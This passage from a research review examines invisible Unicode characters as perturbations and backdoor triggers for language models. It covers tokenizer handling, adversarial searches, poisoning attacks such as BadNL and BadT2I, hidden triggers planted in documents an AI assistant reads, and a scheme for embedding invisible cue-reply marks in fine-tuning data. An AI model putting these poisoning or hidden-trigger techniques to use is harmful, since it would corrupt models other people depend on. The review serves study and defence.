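T5-small's tokenizer was the only one that produced no tokens for some characters, and it did so for six. Flan-T5-small's produced at least one token for every character on its own, but six characters added no tokens when placed after the "A". In seven of the ten tokenizers, the most common result was four extra tokens. Most of these cases probably come from the Format category's 97 tag characters, which take four bytes each. A newer vocabulary does not necessarily represent the characters in fewer tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer never added more than three tokens for a character, whereas GPT-4o's added four for 64 of them.

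Li and colleagues conclude that tokenizers consistently recognise invisible characters, but token counts cannot show whether a model could distinguish one character from another. In both T5 tokenizers, which are SentencePiece Unigram models, each of 124 invisible characters added exactly one token, regardless of its length in bytes. This would be expected if they all became the same unknown-word token. In that case, a trigger that depends only on the presence of such a character could still work, but a message spelled out in different invisible characters would be lost.

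Normalisation is a likely reason for the six exceptions. SentencePiece's default rule turns some special characters into spaces, and a space at the end of a short test string may produce no token. The common zero-width characters are obvious candidates, but the counts do not identify the six. For Flan-T5-small, Li and colleagues infer that the tokenizer merged the six characters with the preceding "A" into a single token. Normalisation would produce the same count and is the simpler explanation, because a merger would require vocabulary entries for "A" with an invisible character attached.

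Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA use SentencePiece with byte fallback, although the paper groups them with RoBERTa as byte-level tokenizers. The results fit the byte-fallback design, which does not merge a character's bytes, so each character becomes either one token or one token per byte. Only one character became two tokens in Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA, compared with 21 in RoBERTa, which is byte-level and can merge some of the bytes. The grouping error does not weaken the main result, because both designs encode the characters without loss.

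For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same test with 1,376 emoji. Across the tokenizers, about 22% of invisible characters and 21% of emoji added exactly one token. Emoji more often added two or three tokens, and invisible characters more often added four or none. The researchers take this as evidence that tokenizers handle emoji no more effectively than invisible characters, even though emoji are common in ordinary text.

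Most of that 22% comes from the two T5 tokenizers. The test covered 1,300 combinations of character and tokenizer. The character added one token in 286 of them, and 248 of those involved T5. With the other eight tokenizers, it added one token in only 38 of 1,040 combinations, under 4%. The combined figure is therefore a poor guide to the large chat models in the test, where one extra token was rare. The newest of those models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so later tokenizers may give different counts.

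### Why tokenizers keep characters that nobody sees

A tokenizer processes an invisible character the same way as a letter unless a developer adds a rule against it. A renderer needs a rule for default-ignorable characters because it has to determine what, if anything, to draw at each position, but a tokenizer doesn't draw text, so it doesn't need to check whether a character has a visible shape.

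Developers also have reasons not to add a normalisation step. People use language models to edit documents and code in which every character may matter. Because byte-level tokens convert back to the exact original bytes, a model can reproduce a file without silent changes. Normalisation loses some of this accuracy. The Unicode Consortium says NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" because it can erase differences in meaning. For example, it changes 2⁵ to 25.

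Many invisible characters are part of correct spelling or of a visible symbol. A model that never received the zero-width non-joiner could not learn where Persian requires it. The woman astronaut emoji consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a rocket, and without the joiner the woman and the rocket appear side by side. The flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales contain invisible tag characters.

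Variation selectors have three approved uses, according to the Unicode Consortium's *StandardizedVariants.txt*: standardised variants of certain characters, registered forms of Chinese characters, and the plain or colourful versions of emoji. A tokenizer could delete a selector with none of these uses, such as one after the "t" in "plot", without harming the text, but it would need the Consortium's lists of approved pairs to identify the ones to keep. Legitimate joiners are harder to identify, because whether one belongs in a word depends on the script and the spelling. A zero-width non-joiner in a Persian word has the same code point and bytes as one that an attacker puts in an English film review.

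## What carries over to poisoning from research on invisible test-time perturbations?

A zero-width space that splits "dull" into unfamiliar tokens can mislead a classifier even if nobody has poisoned its training data. Researchers call this a test-time perturbation, an input change that makes a trained, unpoisoned model err. Chen and colleagues put zero-width characters into training data, but two other groups published work in 2021 that altered only the input to trained models. These two groups' results help show which models invisible characters can affect, and how much of a backdoor's apparent success may come from errors the characters would cause without poisoning.

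### The zero-width attack

In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) inserted zero-width characters into hateful tweets and sent the tweets to commercial text services. Criminals had already used such characters by 2018, when a security company found a phishing campaign that put them into malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters.

The attack program splits each tweet into words, finds the negative ones with a free sentiment tool, and alters only those. One version puts a single zero-width character in the middle of each negative word, and the other puts one between each pair of adjacent letters. The attacker needs no knowledge of the service and no trial and error.

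Pajola and Conti tested 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 1,094 tweets. The characters affected 11 of the services, eight of them heavily. The table gives the median negativity score (0 to 1) that each company's sentiment service assigned to the tweets.

| Service | Original tweets | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
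| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Two hate-speech detectors were affected much less. With an invisible character between every two letters, the median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 on Google's Perspective and from 0.99 to 0.86 on Microsoft's Content Moderator. All four translation services made errors. Google Translate turned one altered sentence, "I wanna kill you", into the Italian for "I love you". Pajola and Conti had not aimed for that translation, and they list the lack of control over the output as a major drawback of the attack.

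Because they could not inspect the commercial models, they also trained their own sentiment classifiers on 1.6 million tweets. Four were recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one unit at a time. The next table shows the percentage of negative tweets that each network labelled positive.

| Unit of text | Units not in the vocabulary | Original | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
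|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | ignored | 5.27 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Characters | replaced by an unknown token | 7.57 | 12.53 | 21.34 |
| Words | ignored | 6.93 | 37.75 | 37.19 |
| Words | replaced by an unknown token | 6.25 | 37.29 | 36.62 |

In the word-based networks, one invisible character makes a word unrecognisable, so adding more to the same word does no further damage. In the character-based network with an unknown token, each added character becomes another unknown token, and the error rate keeps rising. The character-based network that ignores unfamiliar characters receives the same letters as before, so the attack fails.

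That network's error rate nevertheless fell from 5.27% to 3.72%. The invisible characters cannot be the cause if the network never received them, so the original and altered tweets must have differed in some other way. The program split and rejoined each tweet, which may have changed the spacing or punctuation. The difference is small, but it shows why researchers should prepare triggered and untriggered text in exactly the same way before comparing them.

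### "Bad Characters"

Pajola and Conti placed their characters by a fixed rule. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) instead searched each input for the most damaging positions. They studied four kinds of hidden change: invisible characters (the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner), look-alike letters from other scripts, direction controls, and control codes such as backspace that delete a neighbouring character from the display. They gave each input a perturbation budget of zero to five changes, and each inserted invisible character counted as one.

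They used differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs:

1. The program creates 32 random candidates, each of which specifies which characters to insert and where.
2. It runs the model on each altered text and scores how far the output has moved from the original output, or how close it has come to an output the attacker wants.
3. It makes new candidates by taking the values of one candidate and adding a scaled difference between two others. A new candidate replaces the old one if it scores at least as well.
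4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and keeps the best candidate.

The search therefore runs the model about 350 times for each input. For an English-to-French translation model from Facebook, it took 432 seconds per sentence on average, so 500 sentences would take 60 hours on one machine. Each sentence needs a new search because the result is specific to that sentence.

Boucher and colleagues illustrate the effect of invisible characters alone with the sentence "And I think about my father." They scored the French output from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with that of a human translation.

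| Invisible characters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU score | 100 | 19.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The errors occur because the characters split words. A zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about" left "bout" on its own, and the translation contained the French phrase *bout de course*. A zero-width space after "fat" in "father" led to a translation about the speaker's *masse adipeuse*, or body fat. With five characters, the output was mostly the word *Et* ("And") repeated. Because a few wrong words sharply lower the score of a single short sentence, these figures illustrate the effect but do not show its average size.

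Invisible characters also worked against a model for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 99.8% confident that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud." Inserting five zero-width spaces into the first sentence reduced that confidence to 0.3%.

The zero-width characters had no effect on three other models: IBM's toxic comment detector, a model that finds names of people and places, and a model that classifies emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers ignored the characters or that the training data already contained them. For the last two models, the tokenizer is the likelier reason. One is a BERT model and the other is DistilBERT, a smaller relative, and BERT's cleaning step deletes all three zero-width characters. The attack success rates the paper reports for these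 two models, up to 90.2% and 79.2%, therefore come entirely from the other kinds of hidden change.

This result carries over directly to poisoning, because a character that the tokenizer deletes never reaches the model and so cannot work as either a perturbation or a trigger.

The search also gives an attacker some choice of outcome, unlike Pajola and Conti's fixed rule. In the entailment task, Boucher and colleagues targeted each of the three labels in turn and, with five changes, reached the target in up to 80.0% of attempts. When the search received the model's label without probabilities, the maximum was 79.6%. Both figures are maximums across all kinds of hidden change. About a third of the attempts would succeed with no change, because one of the three target labels is the one the model already gives.

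### Planted pages and hidden search queries

Search engines match stored text in a similar way. Boucher and colleagues report that Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life", but none when the query contained 250 zero-width joiners. In a follow-up, *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control the results for specific queries on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

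Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes how someone could use this to promote an unproven drug. The attacker creates websites that praise the drug and puts the same hidden change into its name on every page. After the search engine indexes the pages, the attacker advertises the drug on social media with the altered name. Readers who copy the name into the search box find mainly the attacker's pages, since no other page contains that exact string, while those who type it get the usual results.

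The scheme resembles a backdoor because the attacker plants material in advance and activates it later with a hidden pattern. But the search engine doesn't have to learn anything, because the altered query matches the altered pages. Boucher notes that some users will retype the name and unknowingly remove the hidden characters. A backdoor that depends on unsuspecting users to deliver its trigger has the same weakness.

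### Tests on newer language models

The models of 2021 were mostly small systems built for one task. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones, and many large language models still performed notably well. The researchers found that these models tolerate the kind of chaotic splits and fragmented tokens that greatly damaged the older translation model's performance.

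Size alone may not explain such tolerance. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) covers more than 2,800 attacks on seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. It attributes robustness mainly to architecture and training, not to the number of parameters. That conclusion covers four families of attack together, including look-alike letters and encoded text, so it is only indirect evidence about invisible characters.

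Invisible characters can also reach a model that tolerates them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested hidden instructions on five frontier models, with 8,308 graded outputs, and found that models could decode messages written in invisible characters. OpenAI's models were better at decoding a binary code made of zero-width characters, while Anthropic's were better with tag characters. The researchers suggest that the companies' tokenizers or training data differ.

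To decode a message written in invisible characters, a model has to tell those characters apart. It can therefore have the information it needs to learn a trigger, even if it normally ignores the characters. Poisoned examples would train it to respond to them. A model that passes a perturbation test may still be easy to poison, and the test doesn't measure that risk.

### How the two attacks differ

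| | Test-time perturbation | Poisoning with an invisible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The input | Some of the training data, and usually the later input |
| Search for each input | None with a fixed rule; hundreds of model runs in "Bad Characters" | None, because the same trigger works in many inputs |
| Number of characters | More characters often do more damage | The attacker fixes the number before training |
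| Outcome | Usually an error, sometimes a chosen label | The behaviour in the poisoned examples |
| Who must fail to notice | People who see the input | Also people who check the training data or test the model |
| Where a defence can act | Before the model receives the input | Also before training and in the trained model |

The main advantage of poisoning is that the attacker does the work only once. In the toy attack, the model learns that a zero-width space means "positive", and anyone who knows this can add the character to a new review by hand. The attacker doesn't need to query the model hundreds of times, which an operator might notice or prevent. But the attacker must get poisoned examples into a dataset that someone uses, possibly months before benefiting from the attack.

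Extra invisible characters break more words in a test-time perturbation, while in a trigger they mainly reduce the risk of accidental activation. Pajola and Conti describe an attacker who puts a rare sequence of zero-width characters into a small part of the training data so that the model overfits to it, but they did not test the idea. Boucher and colleagues also list invisible poisoning of training data among the possible uses of their method.

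Poisoning also allows a much wider choice of behaviour. A test-time perturbation can only exploit weaknesses the model already has, so it may be unable to produce a particular label for a particular text. A poisoner can in principle teach any response that the training format allows, such as a fixed sentence, though whether the model learns it depends on the data and training.

Poisoning involves more stages than a test-time attack, which gives the defender more opportunities to stop it. Removing invisible characters from incoming text can stop both attacks, provided the application doesn't need those characters. If the defender removes them only from the training data, this prevents the backdoor but leaves the model open to test-time perturbations, and may even make it more vulnerable because it hasn't been trained on such text.

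### The clean model as a baseline

The perturbation experiments reveal a problem in measuring backdoors. If a zero-width space changes an unpoisoned model's answers, the attack success rate for a poisoned model may include successes that the poisoning didn't cause.

Suppose a researcher tests two classifiers on the same 100 negative film reviews, each with a zero-width space inside one negative word. The target label is "positive". The figures are invented, but those for the clean model are close to Pajola and Conti's results for their word-based networks.

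| Classifier | Labelled positive without the character | Labelled positive with the character |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 7 | 38 |
| Trained on poisoned data | 8 | 97 |

The attack success rate is 97%. Compared with the poisoned model's 8% on unaltered reviews, the trigger appears to add 89 percentage points. But the clean model already reaches 38% on the triggered reviews, so only 59 points separate the two models on the same input:

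$$\text{success beyond the baseline} = 97\% - 38\% = 59 \text{ percentage points}$$

The backdoor in this example is real, and the correction changes only its apparent size, but in a weaker attack the correction can change the conclusion. If the poisoned model labelled 41 of the 100 triggered reviews positive, that would be only three more than the clean model's 38, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing the 41 with the poisoned model's 8% on unaltered reviews would instead suggest a partial backdoor.

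Now suppose the researcher puts the character between two words, so that the tokenizer leaves the words intact. The clean model might then label only 8% of the triggered reviews positive. If the poisoned model reached 97%, the difference would be 89 points, and almost all of the effect would come from the poisoning. The clean model's rate depends on the tokenizer, the position of the character and the target label, so a figure from another experiment cannot replace it.

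The 30 false labels in the toy attack could by themselves make the classifier slightly more positive about everything, and comparison with a clean model would not rule this out. Training a third model on the same false labels, but without the zero-width space, would test this. If it gave the same answers as the backdoored model, the character would not be responsible for the difference from the clean model.

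A fourth test would give the backdoored model a different invisible character, such as a word joiner. A strong response to both characters would suggest that the model had learned a broader pattern, perhaps the unknown-word token or a broken word. This matters to an attacker who wants a secret trigger and to a defender trying to find one.

### A backdoor that produces invisible characters

Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) combined the two lines of research in *Invisible Threats*. They trained an optical character recognition (OCR) model, which extracts text from images, to output an invisible character after an "a" when a small patch of pixels appears near that letter. The invisible character is therefore the backdoor's output, not its trigger. If another program then analyses the extracted text, the character may disrupt it as in Pajola and Conti's attack, even if that program has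 no backdoor.

The researchers made 5,000 images of sentences from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts. They tested four triggers, in grey or colour and either on top of the "a" or to its right. They replaced 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the images with poisoned versions, so the dataset stayed the same size. They trained three models for each combination of trigger and rate, 60 in total, including the unpoisoned ones. Rates this high are unusual, but the poisoned text keeps all its visible letters, so the model can still learn to read from it.

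They measured reading errors with the character error rate, which divides the number of wrong, added and missing characters by the length of the correct text. Their attack success rate combines this with the share of triggers that the model recognises:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{T + (100 - E)}{2}$$

Here $T$ is the percentage of triggers recognised, and $E$ is the percentage character error rate on triggered images after the researchers remove the invisible characters from the output. A good OCR model with no backdoor has $T = 0$ and $E$ close to 0, so it scores about 50%. Under the usual definition of attack success rate, it would score near zero.

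A reported success rate of 90% can also mean that only 80% of triggers were recognised, because with no reading errors the score is $(80 + 100)/2 = 90$. The paper's abstract states that the models output invisible characters for around 90% of poisoned instances. That figure agrees with a combined score of 90% only if the character error rate is 10%.

Other figures are harder to reconcile. Conti and colleagues describe a success rate of 40% at 20% poisoning as alarming, but by their own formula a good model without a backdoor would score higher. The 40% may refer to recognised triggers alone, in which case the combined score would be about 70%. Their conclusion also gives results for poisoning rates of 40% and above 60%, although they tested neither 40% nor 60%.

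The general pattern is more credible than the exact percentages. Success rose with the poisoning rate, and triggers beside the letter worked better than triggers on top of it. Thick fonts weakened the effect, probably because the letter's own pixels obscured the patch. The models remained usable on clean images. Their character error rates stayed below 20%, and performance declined only slightly as poisoning increased. The experiment did not measure how much damage the invisible characters caused in a second program.

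### Who would put the trigger into the input?

Ordinary users do not type secret sequences of zero-width characters. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, object that much research on hidden backdoors concentrates on artificial triggers, such as unusual styles or altered tokens. They consider naturally occurring triggers, such as the name of a person or company, more relevant in practice. Their attacker supplies training data on behalf of someone who wants favourable treatment. The attacker cannot influence the model afterwards but can rely on users to mention the name.

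Filters can find a visible name in the poisoned data. Xue and colleagues therefore rewrite each poisoned example, one token at a time, until it no longer contains the name but still teaches the model to respond to it. With "James Bond" as the trigger for a sentiment classifier, their attack success rate was 93.5%, and 88.1% after several filters had removed suspicious training examples. When the training examples contained the name openly, filtering cut the rate from 97.3% to 14.6%. The method requires a separate search for each poisoned example and knowledge of the model's tokenizer, so poisoning can take more work than in the toy attack.

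The objection is convincing for attacks meant to influence what the general public reads. An invisible trigger would rarely appear in users' own questions, and a backdoor that nobody activates does no harm. The objection is weaker when the attacker, or an accomplice, writes the text that the model will process. Someone who writes a hateful post controls every character of it and wants a moderation model to let it through, so they benefit from a trigger that others don't use by accident.

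*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes attackers who alter the documents that a fact-checking system uses as evidence. It applied the method of "Bad Characters" to a BERT-based model that compares evidence with a claim, and the search often changed the names and main verbs on which the comparison depended. That attack used no poisoning, but someone who can plant an altered document could also plant one with a trigger. Triggers could also be planted in emails and web pages that an AI assistant reads for its user. In these cases the user asks a normal question, and the attacker's text supplies the hidden characters.

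An invisible character that occurs naturally in text can also be a trigger. For example, Persian text commonly contains the zero-width non-joiner, so a backdoor tied to that character could make a model treat people who write in Persian differently without any further action by the attacker.

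## How well did the first backdoors with zero-width triggers work?

Chen and colleagues published the first version of *BadNL* in 2020, with only visible triggers, including misspelled words. In a revised version, presented at a security conference in December 2021, they added an invisible variant of the misspelling. The attacker picks the word at the start, middle or end of a text and inserts zero-width characters or control codes into it. In one example, the hidden characters are in the last word of "Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas". The correct label is neutral, but the backdoored model rated the sentence strongly positive with 99.99% confidence.

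Chen and colleagues tested the trigger on three collections of reviews. They trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network, on IMDB and Amazon reviews. They fine-tuned a large, cased version of BERT on SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The table shows their results for a trigger at the end of the text, along with the dataset sizes and baseline accuracies from their conference slides.

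| Dataset | Labels | Model | Clean training examples | Accuracy of clean model | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | LSTM | 40,000 | 88.18% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| Amazon | 5 | LSTM | 28,000 | 58.92% | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| SST-5 | 5 | BERT | 8,544 | 55.13% | 100% | +1.5 |

The trigger had a 100% success rate on SST-5 in all three positions. The LSTMs had clearly higher success rates and accuracy with the trigger at the end. The 1.5-point accuracy gain on SST-5 is about 33 of the 2,210 test sentences, so it may be due to chance and isn't evidence that a backdoor improves a classifier.

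### How much poisoned data the attack needed

Chen and colleagues add poisoned copies to the clean data and calculate the poisoning rate $p$ from the clean set alone. The poisoned share of the combined set is therefore

$$\frac{p}{1+p}$$

Chen and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 100% for their main experiments, which means that every clean example has a poisoned copy and half of the combined set is poisoned. Few attackers could supply half of someone's training data, so the researchers also looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

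A poisoning rate of 3% was enough for the invisible trigger on SST-5, which meant adding about 256 poisoned sentences to 8,544 clean ones. Simple visible triggers needed only 2%. A trigger that changed the verb's tense needed 4%, and one that replaced a word with a related word needed 6%.

The abstract of Chen and colleagues' conference paper gives a success rate of 98.9% at a 3% poisoning rate, along with an accuracy gain of 1.5%. The introduction reports the same gain but a success rate of 100%. Two different training sets could produce the same gain, or one of the figures may have been copied from the wrong setting. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that a few hundred poisoned sentences are enough.

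### Position and number of characters

In a separate test on IMDB, Chen and colleagues varied the edit distance, which for an invisible trigger is the number of characters inserted into the word. They used 4,000 poisoned reviews, equal to 10% of the clean set.

| Position | Measure | One character | Two characters | Three characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Attack success rate | 89.5% | 90.8% | 100% |
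| Start | Clean accuracy | 82.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Middle | Attack success rate | 71.8% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Middle | Clean accuracy | 84.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| End | Attack success rate | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| End | Clean accuracy | 87.7% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

One zero-width character at the end of a review was enough to trigger the backdoor. With a single character at the start, the model was about six points less accurate than the clean model, a loss that a careful developer might notice. The table gives one result per setting and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs, so small differences between cells mean little.

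The success rates also appear to include reviews that already had the target label. In some of the backdoored examples that Chen and colleagues print, the sentence's correct label was already the target, strongly positive. They also tested a visible trigger that blends a hidden trigger word with a word that fits the context. When they removed the hidden word's influence entirely, success on IMDB fell to 50.3%. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% if the test included both.

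If so, the lower figures in the table flatter the attack. Suppose half of the test reviews were already positive and all of them stayed positive. A success rate of 71.8% would then mean that the trigger changed the label of only about 44% of the negative reviews:

$$\frac{71.8 - 50}{50} \approx 0.44$$

The same correction hardly affects the best results, since 99.9% becomes 99.8%.

### A translation model that adds a sentence

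Chen and colleagues also attacked an English-to-German translation model. They fine-tuned a trained Transformer for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 4,562,102 clean sentence pairs, plus poisoned pairs equal to between 0.1% and 1.0% of that number. When the English sentence contained the trigger, the model was supposed to translate it normally and then add *Ich liebe Deutsch* ("I love German").

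An attack counted as successful only if the whole added sentence appeared in the output. When more than 0.6% of the training data was poisoned, the invisible trigger succeeded over 90% of the time, while the BLEU score on clean text fell by less than 0.2. Although 0.6% is a smaller share than the 3% for SST-5, it is about 27,400 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many examples.

This experiment largely avoids the baseline problem in the sentiment tests, where a clean classifier will often answer "positive" with or without a trigger. A clean translation model has practically no chance of adding *Ich liebe Deutsch* to an unrelated sentence, so nearly every success must come from the poisoning.

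### What people noticed

For the user study, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared texts with and without a trigger. The classifiers had misclassified all the triggered texts. Each worker rated 100 pairs for each of seven triggers, which gave 7,000 ratings in total. They gave a pair 2 if both texts had the same meaning, 1 if the change was acceptable and 0 if it was significant.

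The invisible trigger had the highest average score of the seven, 81.8% higher than the visible misspellings. Scores could not exceed 2, so the misspellings averaged at most 1.1. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to web pages not showing the inserted characters.

That explanation also shows a limit of the study. The workers compared two sentences that looked the same in a browser, so they had no reason to report a change of meaning. The study did not test whether someone inspecting a dataset for tampering, perhaps with an editor that reveals hidden characters, would notice the triggers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) criticises earlier backdoor research for not testing directly and comprehensively whether people notice the attack. The criticism applies to this study despite its 7,000 ratings, because the workers judged meaning.

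### Did the models learn the character or an unknown word?

According to Chen and colleagues, the attack works because the tokenizer replaces a word containing a zero-width character with the unknown-word token, since the altered word is not in its vocabulary. The model then learns to connect this token with the target label. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the same explanation for a different technique, which uses lookalike letters from other scripts.

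If the explanation is right, any unfamiliar word in the same position, such as a rare surname, could activate the backdoor. A defender could then find it by accident, without knowing about invisible characters.

The results for visible misspellings support this account for the LSTMs. The attack program altered letters at random, so the poisoned texts contained many different misspellings. At the end position, these reached 98.9% on IMDB and 92.3% on Amazon, compared with 99.9% and 99.3% for the invisible characters. The models could not have memorised one particular misspelling, but they could have learned the unknown-word token that most of the altered words would have become.

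It would also explain why accuracy on IMDB fell when the trigger was at the start or in the middle. Ordinary reviews contain names and rare words that are missing from the vocabulary, and some of them may have acted as the trigger. Unknown words are less common at the very end, which may be why that position worked so well.

Success in the middle position rose from 71.8% with one zero-width character to 99.6% with three. This increase is unexpected because one character already makes a word unknown, so a second or third inside the same word should change nothing. Differences between training runs could be responsible. Or the tokenizer may have separated the invisible characters from the word and produced an unknown-word token for each, in which case three characters would give a clearer signal than one.

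For BERT, the explanation conflicts with the tokenizer's standard cleaning step, which deletes zero-width spaces, joiners and control codes. After cleaning, a triggered sentence would be identical to the original and get the same label. The attack could then reach 100% success only if the model labeled every sentence strongly positive, which would lower its accuracy to the share of such sentences in the test set, roughly a fifth. But accuracy stayed above 55%.

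So if the reported results are correct, some trace of the trigger did reach the model. The researchers may have bypassed BERT's cleaning step by splitting the text into words themselves and looking these up in BERT's vocabulary. Or they may have used characters that the cleaning step keeps, such as variation selectors. But the cleaning step deletes all the zero-width characters that Chen and colleagues name as examples (U+200B, U+200C and U+200D).

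The paper does not specify which of the candidate characters the SST-5 experiment used, and it does not link to code that would show how the researchers prepared the text. An attacker who only supplies data does not choose the victim's tokenizer, so a backdoor that depends on a modified cleaning step would fail against a developer who uses BERT's tokenizer unmodified. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence that the attack works on standard BERT systems.

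The misspelling results for BERT are also puzzling. Its tokenizer can usually split a misspelled English word into shorter pieces in its vocabulary, so "stadic" for "static" should not become an unknown word. Yet random misspellings reached 99.8% on SST-5. BERT may have learned to recognise oddly split words at the end of a sentence, which is a broader pattern than any single token.

A researcher could separate these explanations by putting a rare emoji or an ordinary misspelling where the trigger normally goes in a negative sentence. If the model labeled both versions "strongly positive", it would have learned only that the word was unusual. High accuracy on clean SST-5 sentences can't rule this out, because plain English sentences rarely produce BERT's unknown-word token.

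Tokenizers that encode unfamiliar characters as bytes don't have this limitation. A model with such a tokenizer could in principle learn to respond to a zero-width space but not to a zero-width non-joiner. *Reverse CAPTCHA* used these two characters as 0 and 1 in its binary code.

### Later attacks on image generators

Researchers appear to have published few later tests of zero-width characters or variation selectors as triggers in text classifiers. Much of the work on hidden triggers has studied other kinds. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes triggers based on syntax, writing style, dates and combinations of words. These contain no unusual code points for a filter to detect.

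The terms used in this field can mislead. The "invisible poison" in You and Lowd's title consists of subtle stylistic features of fully visible text. Chen and colleagues call their zero-width trigger "steganography-based", after the practice of hiding messages in harmless material, but *Steganographic Backdoor Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses the term for ordinary words selected by an optimisation program. The paper argues that classical steganography is unsuitable for backdoors because the model would have to decode the hidden signal. This objection does not apply to a zero-width trigger that carries no message, because the model only needs to detect its presence.

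The clearest later use of a zero-width trigger is in text-to-image models. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack tested on Stable Diffusion. One version makes the model draw a different object from the one described, such as a cat instead of a dog.

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the description. To train the backdoor, Zhai and colleagues take pictures of cats with their captions. They change "cat" to "dog" in each caption and add the trigger. The model in training then learns to remove noise from these pictures as an untouched copy of the model would with the original caption. In simplified notation, training minimises

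$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{trigger, dog}}) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t, t, c_{\text{cat}})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy cat picture at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded caption, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the model in training predicts, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction of the untouched copy. A second term uses dog pictures with normal captions to keep the two models' predictions close when there is no trigger.

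This version of the attack needs at most 500 examples of the two objects, and the shortest BadT2I attacks take 2,000 training steps. But the attacker must control the training, for example as a contractor or as the publisher of a ready-made model. That is a stronger assumption than in *BadNL*, where the attacker only needs to supply the data.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applied BadT2I with a zero-width space before the name of the object. The researchers trained six models, one for each direction of three swaps: dog and cat, tiger and zebra, and bike and motorbike. They used four to develop a backdoor detection method and two to test it. Because the trigger works together with a particular word, a stray zero-width space elsewhere in a description would be less likely to reveal the backdoor.

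### Code models

According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), source code with a trigger added must still compile and behave as before, or automated tools will filter it out. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) concludes from this requirement that the stealthy triggers developed for ordinary text cannot be applied to code.

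That conclusion is too broad for invisible characters. A zero-width space causes an error inside a Python variable name, but it has no effect inside a comment because Python ignores comments. The model may still receive the character. CodeBERT, a common test model in this research, uses RoBERTa's tokenizer, which produced at least one extra token for each of the 130 invisible characters in the test of ten tokenizers.

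Attackers of code models have nevertheless mostly used visible triggers. One common choice is dead code, which is code that never affects the program's result. *AKRASIA* (2026), an attack on code models that write out their reasoning, uses comments, dead code, and a combination that activates the backdoor only when both are present. It also has variants that follow a grammar or adapt to the surrounding code, and none of its triggers relies on invisible characters.

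Using a zero-width character in a comment would be a small change to such an attack, so the shortage of experiments isn't evidence that it would fail. For models that generate text, more direct evidence comes from fine-tuning on documents that contain sequences of invisible characters.

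## Can large language models learn invisible sequences from fine-tuning data?

The clearest evidence that large language models can learn invisible sequences comes from a benign use. Li and colleagues put invisible marks, each containing a cue and a reply, into blog posts, poems and news articles. They fine-tuned language models on these texts and tested whether the cue made a model produce the reply. Like a data poisoner, an author who marks documents this way can alter them before someone collects them but doesn't control the training.

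### How a mark works

Each mark is a sequence of eight groups of four invisible characters. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply. With an alphabet of 121 characters, there are 121¹², or about 10²⁵, possible replies, so a model is extremely unlikely to produce the right one by chance.

The scheme works in five steps:

1. A program divides the document into chunks. Blog posts and poems have two halves, and news articles have chunks of 200 words.
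2. In the first chunk, the program inserts the first four groups of the cue between the words, one group at a time, and repeats them until the chunk ends.
3. In the second chunk, it does the same with the fifth group of the cue and the three groups of the reply. Longer documents alternate between these two kinds of chunk.
4. To test a model, the auditor gives it a first chunk and the beginning of the second, up to the fifth group. The prompt now contains the whole cue but none of the reply.
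5. The model continues the text for up to 200 tokens. The program deletes all visible characters from the output and looks for the 12 characters of the reply in the correct order.

In the following miniature example, the letters A to H stand for the eight groups, which a reader would not see:

- First chunk: Rain ⟨A⟩ fell all ⟨B⟩ night on ⟨C⟩ the old ⟨D⟩ roofs.
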